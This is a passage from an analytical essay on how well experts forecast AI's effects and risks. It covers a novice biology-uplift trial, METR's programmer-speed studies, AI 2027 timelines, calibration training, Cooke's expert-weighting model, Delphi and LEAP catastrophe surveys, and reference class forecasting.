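| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Assumption in planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three tasks, compared with five of those without it. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, as forecast, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million. The forecast for the internet-only group was less clearly wrong, because a true rate of 12% would still have given about a 9% chance of five or fewer successes.

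The trial was less decisive about uplift, the improvement that comes from access to AI. The forecasters' medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25. The trial had so few successes that its result is compatible with a multiplier anywhere from 0.25 to 2.6, which includes the forecasters' figure. When Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they did not finish. The trial is decent evidence against a very large uplift from the models of mid-2025, but not against a modest one.

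The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate in absolute terms, but their median forecasts imply that AI would multiply success by only 1.3, close to the combined estimate. They seem mainly to have misjudged how hard the work is for a beginner, which skilled people often forget. The superforecasters did best overall, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and with only 17 virologists the comparison is rough.

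Experts could badly underestimate AI on the virology test and overestimate it in the laboratory because the two studies measured different things. On the test, an AI model answered precise questions written by experts. In the trial, novices had to know what to ask, recognise wrong answers and then do the work by hand. They even had access to o3, the same model that had matched the best virologists.

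The evidence from the trial fits this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some skills are easier to learn by watching. About 40% of the participants with AI never showed a model a picture of their work. Those who used AI more were no more successful on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this. Better training might have helped, so practised users might have achieved more than these participants did.

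A little arithmetic shows how a large gain in knowledge can have a small effect on results. Suppose a novice must first work out what to do and then carry it out. AI doubles the chance of working it out from 40% to 80%, but the chance of carrying it out stays at 10%:

without AI: 0.40 × 0.10 = 4%

with AI: 0.80 × 0.10 = 8%

In groups of about 77 people, this would mean roughly three successes without AI and six with it. A trial of this size would usually fail to detect that doubling. If people or machines later became better at the second step, AI's help with the first would matter much more.

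### From uplift to the risk of an epidemic

Experts in the biology studies also estimated the danger itself. In the first study, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% per year, rising to 1.5% assuming AI had matched the top virology team. The experts thought safeguards on AI models, combined with checks on synthetic DNA orders, could remove most of the added risk from more helpful AI.

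The assumption had come true by the time of the second study, but the median forecast was again 0.3%. This suggests that experts found the test result less alarming once it had happened than they had when imagining it, perhaps because they had pictured a model that was better at everything, including helping novices. The second study had different participants and a slightly broader definition of the disaster, so the figures don't show that any particular person failed to update their forecast.

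After learning how poorly the novices had done, 26 of the 65 forecasters who returned lowered their estimates of the risk, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A change of that size seems sensible, because the trial tested only one possible route to an epidemic, with one generation of models and one group of novices, mostly undergraduates.

The forecasters also predicted the result of repeating the trial with newer models in 2026. Their median forecast was a 7% success rate with AI, and half of them predicted between 6% and 7.5%. Their agreement doesn't mean the forecast is precise. In a group of 77 people with a true success rate of 7%, chance alone would typically move the result by about three percentage points. The forecasters had also just seen a result of 5.2%, and people tend to stay too close to a number they have just seen.

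### Programmers who felt faster

METR found a similar gap between expectations and results in software development. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one.

The programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Economists expected a reduction of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. In fact, the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Even after finishing, they believed it had reduced their time by 20%.

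The trial was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. It also covered an unusual situation, in which the programmers already knew their projects so well that an AI tool could add little to their knowledge. But their mistake is important whatever the exact slowdown, because they misjudged the direction of the effect even after doing the work themselves. They couldn't see how long the same task would have taken without AI, so experience gave them little feedback on whether it saved time.

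In February 2026, METR reported a follow-up study with newer tools. This time people worked about 4% faster with AI in one group and 20% faster in another, though the margins of error for both groups included the possibility of no speedup. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that required them to do some tasks without it. The forecasters of 2025 may therefore have been right about the direction of change, even though they were wrong about that year's tools.

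### GPT-2

An AI company had also overestimated, in an earlier warning, how much people would misuse a new model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs. The company held back the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

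For GPT-2 itself, the warning looks like a false alarm. OpenAI released the full model to the public in November 2019, after a nine-month delay, and no large wave of abuse followed, so the delay can't explain the lack of harm. But OpenAI's staff, like the biologists who signed the Berg letter, had not claimed that harm was likely. They called the delay an experiment and gave no probability, so we can't score their judgment.

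OpenAI was right about the kinds of misuse but wrong about which model would make them common. People now use much more capable models for spam, impersonation and fake news. Sceptics sometimes cite GPT-2 to show that AI companies exaggerate danger, while supporters reply that the warning was just early. Both have a point, but people can always defend a warning this way if it gave no date.

### Dates that keep moving

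In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon surpasses people at almost everything. The scenario described a fast but plausible path, and its authors' own estimates were mostly later. The group's model gave a median date of December 2028 for an AI that could outperform the best human programmers, while co-author Eli Lifland estimated 2030.

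By late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, was saying that AGI would probably arrive around 2030, a little later than he had thought in April. In 2026 the group moved its estimates earlier again, first slightly and then sharply. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, every author thought that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

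Forecasts should change with new evidence, but the group's dates have moved later and then earlier within about 18 months. Anyone using one of these forecasts should therefore pay more attention to the whole range of dates than to the median.

The group has also graded *AI 2027* against events. In mid-2026 it judged that progress had been about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, depending on the measures used. The scenario had done well on the automation of programming but worse on politics. For example, China had not merged its leading AI projects as the scenario described. The grading is useful, but the group was assessing its own work and had some freedom in choosing the measures.

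Their forecasts depend heavily on how much AI already speeds up programming. In a simple version of the group's model from mid-2026, programming becomes fully automated when AI makes it 20 times as fast. If *U* is the current speed with AI relative to working without it, and the gain, *U* − 1, doubles every *D* months, then:

months until automation = *D* × log₂(19 / (*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo assumed that AI currently doubled the speed of programming and that this gain would double every five months. Other values for the current gain, *U*, give quite different dates, even with the same rate of growth.

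| Source of the estimate | Current speed with AI (*U*) | Months until automation |
|---|---|---|
| METR's follow-up, lower result | 1.04 | 44 |
| METR's follow-up, higher result | 1.2 | 33 |
| Kokotajlo's own estimate | 2 | 21 |
| Survey of Anthropic's staff | 4 | 13 |

The differences are partly real, since Anthropic's staff had newer models and did different work from METR's programmers. But METR's first trial showed that programmers can be wrong about whether AI is helping them. Kokotajlo allowed for this by using a lower figure than the staff survey's. He also argued that a constant exaggeration would not explain why the staff's estimates had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That argument is reasonable unless the staff's enthusiasm had also grown. The November update relied mainly on another estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at one company, so direct measurements of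 such speedups would be especially valuable.

The larger panel, LEAP, expects much slower progress. In the spring of 2026, its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it around 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Unlike the AI Futures Project's definition of AGI, LEAP's sets a limit on cost and requires a commercial product, but this can't account for a gap of about two decades between the two forecasts.

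Some of these forecasts can be checked soon, though a miss would be weaker evidence than people may expect. In November, forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave between a 35% and a 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If a sceptic gives 5%, success by then would favour the AI Futures Project by between 7 to 1 and 13 to 1, while a miss would favour the sceptic by less than 3 to 1. If governments or companies deliberately slow AI down, the forecast will not have had a fair test.

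### High scores, small effects and quiet years

Forecasters mostly underestimated AI's test scores and its progress in mathematics, but they overestimated some of its practical effects, at least in the short run. These errors don't justify a general rule for correcting forecasts, because the underestimates largely reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, and the evidence on practical effects comes mainly from two trials of tools from 2025. The measured effect of AI in software had changed direction a year later.

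The pattern does show a weakness in arguments on both sides. Anyone who infers from a high test score that AI is dangerous has to explain how a person would turn the answers into harm. Inferring from the novice trial that AI is safe requires explaining why the gap between answers and results will last as the models improve.

None of these results tests a forecast of catastrophe, and years without one will add evidence slowly. Even ten years without a human-caused epidemic would be only about 1.13 times as likely if the yearly risk were 0.3% as if it were 1.5%.

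## Training, weighting and combining expert judgments

Researchers will not soon learn whose forecasts of an AI catastrophe are good, so they have looked for ways to improve forecasts in advance. Some methods change how people think before they give an estimate, and others change how researchers combine several people's estimates. Nearly all the good evidence on these methods comes from questions whose answers researchers already knew or soon learned, such as those about general knowledge or political events a few months away.

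### Writing down the other side

People may be overconfident partly because they think of reasons why their answer is right and then stop. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) tested this idea with two-choice questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions and said how likely each answer was to be right. For another ten, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against both options. In the second experiment, other people chose an answer and then wrote only one or two reasons.

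The table shows overconfidence, which is average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers.

| What people wrote | People | Overconfidence on ordinary questions | Overconfidence after writing reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both options | 68 | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| One reason against their answer | 55 | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| One reason for their answer | 66 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
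| One reason of each kind | 68 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

Listing all the reasons removed about two-thirds of the overconfidence, mostly because the share of correct answers rose by 4 points, which could have been luck. Average confidence fell by only 2.3 points. Practice might also have helped, since everyone in this experiment answered the ordinary questions first, but people in the second experiment showed no sign of improving with practice.

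Koriat and colleagues concluded that the improvement comes from giving reasons against an answer. The evidence for this is weaker than that from the first experiment. Writing one contrary reason lowered overconfidence by 2.2 points, which chance could explain, although a separate measure of calibration improved significantly. That measure improved just as much among people who wrote one reason for and one against, but in that group the change was not statistically significant.

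Writing a reason in favour had almost no effect, presumably because people had already thought of one. So an expert who gives many reasons for a conclusion has not shown that their stated confidence is right. People also found it hard to argue against themselves. Of the 66 asked for a contrary reason, 11 wrote mostly supporting ones, and Koriat and colleagues left them out of the main analysis.

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) report two experiments with about 150 participants in all. One tested how people judge new evidence on a social issue, and the other how they test an impression of someone's personality. Telling people to consider the opposite reduced their bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The experiments measured bias in handling evidence, so they don't show how much the instruction improves calibration.

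Listing arguments against a suggested value seems to help experts too. When Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer gave experts a suggested value for something they had to judge, it influenced them less if they listed arguments against it.

All of this depends on someone being able to think of the contrary reasons. The mechanics who saw an incomplete fault tree for a car barely noticed what was missing. *Known Unknowns* (2015) says that "consider the alternative" tends to improve calibration, but proposes that people also list what they don't know. In its experiments, listing unknowns worked better than considering the alternative, and it lowered confidence mainly on subjects where people had been overconfident. This is useful because a technique that lowered confidence across the board would also weaken well-founded judgments.

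### An hour of training

Practice with feedback can improve calibration quickly, at least on the questions people practise. Koriat and colleagues describe a study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which 12 people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and received feedback on their calibration after each session. Their overconfidence fell from 6.3 points to 2.0, and nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. But the improvement did not carry over to questions with different content.

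From 2011 to 2015, the Good Judgment Project competed in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. The questions were about real events, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. To test whether training improved forecasts, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to receive probability training or none. The training took less than an hour and covered common biases and techniques such as starting from base rates and averaging several estimates.

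Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock reported in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) that in each of the four years, trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6–11% better than those of untrained forecasters. A 10% improvement would lower a Brier score from 0.20 to 0.18, which is modest but remarkable for an hour's training. Random assignment and four years of results make this much stronger evidence than a laboratory quiz.

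The improvement in Brier score from 0.20 to 0.18 is still weak evidence that training helps with very unlikely events, because a tenfold error in a small probability barely changes the score. If the true chance of a disaster is 1%, forecasting 0.1% worsens the score on average by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. The improvement is about 250 times as large. Training could therefore produce much better scores without making anyone better at telling a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

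The project also selected people for their accuracy. Murphy and colleagues explain that most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of the IARPA tournament, and the rest through a later public tournament. They stayed accurate over several years, so they weren't just lucky. But they had shown their skill mainly on geopolitics, and in the 2022 tournament they underestimated AI's progress more than the experts did.

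### A racing team on a cold day

Training is of little use if people apply it only when they know they are being tested. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested this with graduate business students in Paris, who played a detective video game that teaches players to look for evidence against their own theories. The game was originally made for the US director of national intelligence, according to PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*.

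The students also solved a business case modelled on the Challenger launch, in an ordinary class where nobody mentioned the game. Each student led a racing team and had to decide whether to race on a cold day. One graph showed the temperatures at which the team's engines had failed, and another showed the races without a failure. A student had to compare the two to see that the engine was almost certain to fail. Some students had played the game before this class, and others were due to play it afterwards.

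Among the 108 untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 trained ones. As a proportion of the untrained rate, the reduction is:

(72.2 − 58.8) / 72.2 = 18.6%

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gave this figure as 29% when first printed, but the publisher's abstract has 19%. Either way, nearly three in five trained students still made the wrong choice.

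The students had picked their own training dates, so those who trained early might have been better decision-makers to begin with. Sellier and colleagues found that adjusting for grades and test scores didn't remove the effect. Among the 50 students who trained within a day of the class, half of those who had already trained chose to race, compared with 86% of those who had not. Students who trained the day before probably differed little from those who trained the day after, so this comparison is fairly good evidence of a training effect. With so few students, though, the true difference could be anywhere from 6 to 54 percentage points. There seems to be no replication with random assignment, and Sellier and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance.

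It is also unclear what the students learned. Trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing, but they didn't write significantly more against it or pay more attention to temperature. Because withdrawing was the right answer, a game that only made people more cautious would have produced the same result. Sellier and colleagues found that trained students were slightly less confident and that this didn't explain their choices, but people can be both cautious and confident, so this doesn't rule out greater caution. A second case, in which racing was the right choice, would have been a better check. It would also have shown whether training against false reassurance leads to more false alarms.

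### Weighting experts by their record

When experts disagree, analysts can give more weight to those who have done better on similar questions. Roger Cooke's classical model is the best-known way to do this, and many of the Delft panels used it.

Each expert gives three values for every question. The true value should have a 5% chance of falling below the first, 50% below the second and 95% below the third. The experts answer both the questions under study and calibration questions, which are test questions with checkable answers like those in the Delft studies. The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, and if an expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

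The researchers then measure how far the expert's results differ from those percentages:

*I* = Σ *s* × ln(*s* / *p*)

Here *s* is the share of true values that fell in each interval and *p* is the share that should have. The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. One calculates it for *N* questions by comparing 2*NI* with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

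An expert could get a good accuracy score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores how informative the ranges are. The researchers take a range wide enough to cover all the experts' values and calculate what fraction of it, *r*, each of the expert's four intervals takes up. The information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, is Σ *p* × ln(*p* / *r*), averaged over the questions.

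An expert's weight is their accuracy score multiplied by their information score, or zero if the accuracy score is below a cutoff. The researchers scale the weights to add up to 100%, then use them to average the experts' probability distributions.

Suppose three experts answer 20 calibration questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, every question has a scale from 0 to 100, and each expert always gives 50 as the middle value.

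| | True values in the four intervals | Range on each question | Accuracy score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect calibration | 1, 9, 9, 1 | | 1 | | |
| Expert A | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 20 to 80 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 33% |
| Expert B | 2, 7, 9, 2 | 35 to 65 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 67% |
| Expert C | 5, 4, 5, 6 | 45 to 55 | 0.00001 | 1.76 | 0% |

Expert C gives very precise answers but gets no weight, because the truth fell outside C's ranges 11 times out of 20. B missed four times out of 20, twice as often as A, but still gets twice A's weight, because four misses could easily be bad luck and B's ranges are half as wide as A's.

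Suppose the experts estimate the chance that a dam will leak faster than is safe, and A says 10%, B says 20% and C says 0.1%. With equal weights the combined estimate is 10%, but with the weights in the table it is about 17%.

Weights will look better than they are if researchers test them on the same questions they used to set them. Colson and Cooke avoided this in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). For each of 33 studies, they repeatedly set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. On a measure that multiplies accuracy by information, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about once in 1,000 times.

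Performance weighting did better overall than equal weighting because its combined ranges were about twice as informative, although their accuracy scores were about three-quarters as high. That trade-off may suit someone who needs a precise estimate, but someone setting a safety limit may care more about avoiding surprises and prefer equal weighting.

In an earlier test, the decision analyst Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and found no clear advantage for performance weights. Cooke objected that leaving out a question an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight when the weights are tested on that question. The objection is reasonable, but the dispute shows that the advantage is too small to appear under every method of testing.

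### Averages, medians and Delphi rounds

Even a plain average of forecasts improves on a typical member of the group. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 50%. If the event happens, their Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53, while their average forecast of 30% scores 0.49. If it doesn't happen, their scores average 0.13 and the 30% forecast scores 0.09. The average forecast always scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average, because the Brier score squares the errors.

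The median is less sensitive to extreme answers than the average. If five experts put a risk at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 90%, the median is 2% and the average is nearly 20%. Neither is always better, because the median limits the influence of a wild guess but also that of an expert who has noticed something the others missed. Estimates of AI risk are often about this uneven, so it matters whether a survey reports the median or the average.

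In the Delphi method, experts answer alone, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and revise their answers over further rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for the most senior or talkative person to dominate, and reading others' reasons can clear up misunderstandings about the question. But experts can also change their answers merely to conform to the group, so agreement after several rounds is not evidence that the answer is right.

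### Calibration questions about AI

Researchers could easily write calibration questions about AI's near future, such as the longest time horizon that METR will report by December. Experts who do badly on these would get less weight on other questions. But the accuracy score treats questions as independent, and questions about AI capabilities mostly aren't. Someone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have predicted scores that were too low on many tests, and the classical model would have counted that one mistake many times. Including questions about adoption, accidents and regulation would help.

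It is harder to know whether the weights are right for a question about catastrophe. The Delft panels had this problem too, but their calibration questions were usually more like the question the experts had to answer. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks. If that is generally true, weighting experts by short-run accuracy will either barely change a group's estimate of the risk of catastrophe or change it more or less at random.

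Weighting experts by their forecasting record would be more useful for quantities that fall between test scores and catastrophes. For example, Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the FBI publishes a new figure each year. LEAP's experts forecast $25 billion for 2026 if AI progresses slowly and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. Experts' records on such questions would at least show how well they forecast harm.

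### Two panels on AI catastrophe

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 AI specialists from 37 countries, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For each risk they knew about, the specialists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Between 34 and 163 specialists rated each of the 24 risks, and 79% of the panel completed all three rounds.

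For 18 of the 24 risks, the average expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more, assuming governments and companies took no new precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With practical and cost-effective precautions, that figure fell to 12%, and four other risks stayed above 10%.

"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or comparable harm to something intangible, such as democracy. The United States spent about $100 billion on Y2K repairs, and five years of cybercrime at the 2025 rate would cost about as much. An expert who added up losses over five years and blamed AI for most of them might therefore consider a catastrophe nearly certain, while one who imagined a single terrible event would give a much lower figure. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have pictured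 different kinds of harm, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below 10%.

They also list problems with the panel. The participants were specialists in AI risk without a proven record in forecasting, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Each participant rated only their own areas, where they may be especially concerned. The participants disagreed most about how probable the worst outcomes are.

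A press release from the University of Queensland (2026) said that the experts saw at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI over the next five years. This sounds like an estimate for all the risks together, which the study did not ask for. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

If all 18 risks always occurred together, the overall probability would be only 10%. Saeri and colleagues expect the risks to be correlated and warn against inferring a high overall probability from their results.

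In its ninth survey, in May and June 2026, LEAP asked experts about a far worse outcome, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability of such a catastrophe.

| Assumed AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
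|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI can match or surpass the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Delphi panel's 21.5% and LEAP's 1% for 2030 are compatible. The catastrophe in LEAP would kill roughly 800 million people. LEAP also reports medians, while the Delphi study reports averages, which a few very worried experts can raise.

LEAP also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Superforecasters gave much lower estimates of the danger than experts did in 2022, but these answers show that they are not less worried about every kind of AI harm.

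The Institute cautions that comparing the two scenarios only partly identifies the extra risk from rapid progress, because a world with rapid progress might also differ in other ways, such as how fiercely countries compete. Forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a catastrophe could kill so many people.

### How wording moves the numbers

The way a question is asked can considerably change experts' answers. Sarma and colleagues report that framing shifts AI researchers' timelines by 10 to 15 years, even with the same definition of the technology. This shift is about as large as the 13-year change in the median forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so anyone comparing surveys needs to check that the questions match.

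In their 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked different researchers different questions about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median probability was 5% that advances in AI would cause such an outcome, and 10% that humans' inability to control AI would cause it. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second probability should have been no higher than the first. Perhaps naming a more specific cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

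The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in a survey published in 2023. People who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. Others gave it as "1 in" some number, after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller. A member of LEAP's team has argued that the gap reflects the difficulty of measuring very small probabilities rather than a general problem with wording. That may be right, but the probability of a catastrophe might also be very small.

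LEAP also had trouble with wording in 2025. In its first survey, experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030, then estimated what percentage of the panel would eventually pick each one as the best match. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues originally reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

A share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, that 90% of the panel would recognise it if it came, and that 20% would wrongly see rapid progress if it didn't. The expert should forecast a vote share of:

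(0.20 × 0.90) + (0.80 × 0.20) = 34%

After critics pointed out the error, the Institute corrected its paper and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The correction can't show how people had understood the question, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. The Institute had a good reason to ask about votes, because it can score those forecasts in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". A critic suggested asking for the probability as well.

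Critics also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including robots that can load a dishwasher, and that people who expected less had no scenario to match their view. One of the survey's designers replied that they could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some participants thought AI had already reached that level.

Mistaking vote shares for probabilities affects the overall estimate of catastrophic risk, because LEAP's estimates for 2100 depend on the scenario and must be weighted by each scenario's probability. If we leave out the moderate scenario for simplicity, a 20% chance of rapid progress gives an overall risk of 3.6%, while using the 34% vote share instead gives 4.7%.

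## Reference classes and the difficulty of choosing one for AI

Training and weighting adjust the estimates experts already have, whereas reference class forecasting has experts start from how similar cases turned out.

About fifty years ago, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was in Israel helping to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes an interview in which he recalls asking everyone in the group to write down when they would hand in a finished book. All the answers fell between a year and a half and two and a half years. Then he asked one member, an expert on curricula, how similar groups had done. The expert said that about 40% had never finished, and he couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years. He also rated this group slightly below average. He had known all this a few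 minutes earlier, when he wrote down an optimistic estimate like everyone else's.

The group carried on anyway. The project took eight years, and schools rarely used the result. Kahneman later called the group's first way of thinking the inside view, because it considered only the project at hand, and called the expert's second answer the outside view.

### From a textbook to a road

Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the method in 1979. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, later helped develop a version for the British government, which wanted more realistic transport budgets. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) sets out this version in three steps. The forecaster first chooses a class of past projects, large enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough for the projects to be comparable. The forecaster then finds out how those projects turned out, and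 finally decides where the new one belongs among them.

For roads, the class consisted of 172 completed projects. Half overran their estimates by more than 15%, a fifth by more than 32% and a tenth by more than 45%. A planner who estimates that a new road will cost £100 million can therefore budget £115 million if the government accepts a 50% risk of overrunning the budget, or £145 million if it accepts only a 10% risk.

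| Acceptable chance of an overrun | Addition to the estimate | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | £115 million |
| 20% | 32% | £132 million |
| 10% | 45% | £145 million |

The planner doesn't have to guess whether bad weather or a contractor's bankruptcy will affect this road, because past overruns already reflect the effects of such surprises.

Planners may still know something special about their own road. Suppose a detailed study suggests that it will not overrun at all, and the correlation between such studies and actual overruns has been 0.3. The planner should move from the typical overrun towards the study's figure, but only in proportion to that correlation:

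15% + 0.3 × (0% − 15%) = 10.5%

In the first recorded use of the official British figures, consultants reviewed the plan for an Edinburgh tram line in October 2004. The promoters had estimated a cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism. Judging by past rail projects, they needed to add 57% instead to have an 80% chance of staying within budget, which would bring the total to £400 million.

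Edinburgh eventually built a different line, so we can't check that forecast. But Lord Hardie, who led the public inquiry, said the business case for the later line left out the recommended allowance for optimism (The Edinburgh Reporter, *Edinburgh tram inquiry report published today*, 2023). Councillors expected the line to cost no more than £545 million, but a shortened version cost about £836 million. Hardie mainly blamed mismanagement and a contract that stopped work during disputes. A forecaster in 2004 could not have predicted that contract but could still have expected an overrun.

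### Whether the forecasts improved

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared 39 large British transport projects, approved after the government made reference class forecasting compulsory in 2003, with an official study of 50 earlier public projects. The average overrun was 38% in the earlier projects and 5% in the later ones. British planners aimed for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of their projects did. American planners, who did not use the method, aimed for a 70% chance, but only 53% of their 68 projects stayed within budget. If the true chances had matched these targets, a result at least as good as Britain's would occur by luck about one time in ten, and one at least as bad as America's well under one time in a hundred.

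The fall in overruns from 38% to 5% probably exaggerates the benefit. The earlier study covered public projects in general, while 35 of the 39 later projects were roads, which tend to have smaller overruns (Flyvbjerg gives averages of 20% for roads and 45% for rail). Park also counted only completed projects. Kahneman's curriculum expert would have been much too hopeful if he had similarly left out the 40% of groups that gave up. A bigger budget also reduces overruns without lowering costs, and Flyvbjerg warns that people may spend a reserve simply because it is there.

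Individual British projects still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. The method seems to have corrected most of the average error without making individual projects predictable, so a planner who gave a narrow range around the corrected figure would be overprecise.

The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) reviews studies that compare reference class forecasting with other methods. In one, researchers used three-quarters of a set of 420 Turkish building projects to calculate how much to add to estimates, then tested these additions on the rest. The adjusted estimates were more accurate than the conventional ones. In another, with 56 construction projects, the narrowest class (past projects by the same company) gave the most accurate forecasts. A study of infrastructure in Saudi Arabia found that modelling the causes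 of overruns worked better than using reference classes. The consultancy that wrote the review holds the database that grew out of Flyvbjerg's, so it has an interest in the method, but it still recommends combining the outside view with the inside view.

### One tunnel in three classes

Suppose British planners want to build a railway tunnel and estimate its cost at £1 billion. The tunnel would fit at least three reference classes in the government's 2020 data.

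| Class | Past projects | Median overrun | Budget with an even chance of being enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| British rail projects | 18 | 12% | £1.12 billion |
| Bridges and tunnels worldwide | 117 | 20% | £1.20 billion |
| British bridges and tunnels | 6 | 51% | £1.51 billion |

The tunnel belongs to all three classes. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the base rates alone don't show which class to use. A narrower class contains closer matches but fewer of them. The consultants considered fewer than 20 projects too few and recommended worldwide data for bridges and tunnels, which would mean a budget of £1.20 billion. They found no statistically significant difference between British bridges and tunnels and those elsewhere, but with only six British projects they could easily have missed a real difference.

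The average of the three medians is about 28%, which gives a budget of £1.28 billion. Averaging limits the damage from choosing a bad reference class. If 51% is the right figure, the average is 23 percentage points too low, while the British rail median is 39 points too low.

But averaging doesn't settle whether it matters more that the project is British or that it is a tunnel. It also counts the six British bridges and tunnels twice, because they are among the 117. Adding a fourth class, rail projects worldwide, with a median of 19%, would lower the average to about 26% without any new information about the tunnel. Promoters and opponents of a project can therefore each get the figure they want by choosing which classes to include.

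Kahneman's advice in the interview was to look at several classes and, if they disagree, to "do some more thinking". Here that would mean finding out why the six British projects went so badly. If they all met the same kind of difficult ground, and the new tunnel will too, 51% is probably the best starting point even though it rests on six cases. Setting the rule for choosing a class before seeing the results also makes it harder to pick a class because of the answer it gives.

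### What AI resembles

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put AI in a class with electricity, computers and the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that such general-purpose technologies take decades to change the economy. Electricity barely affected productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines to get much benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours.

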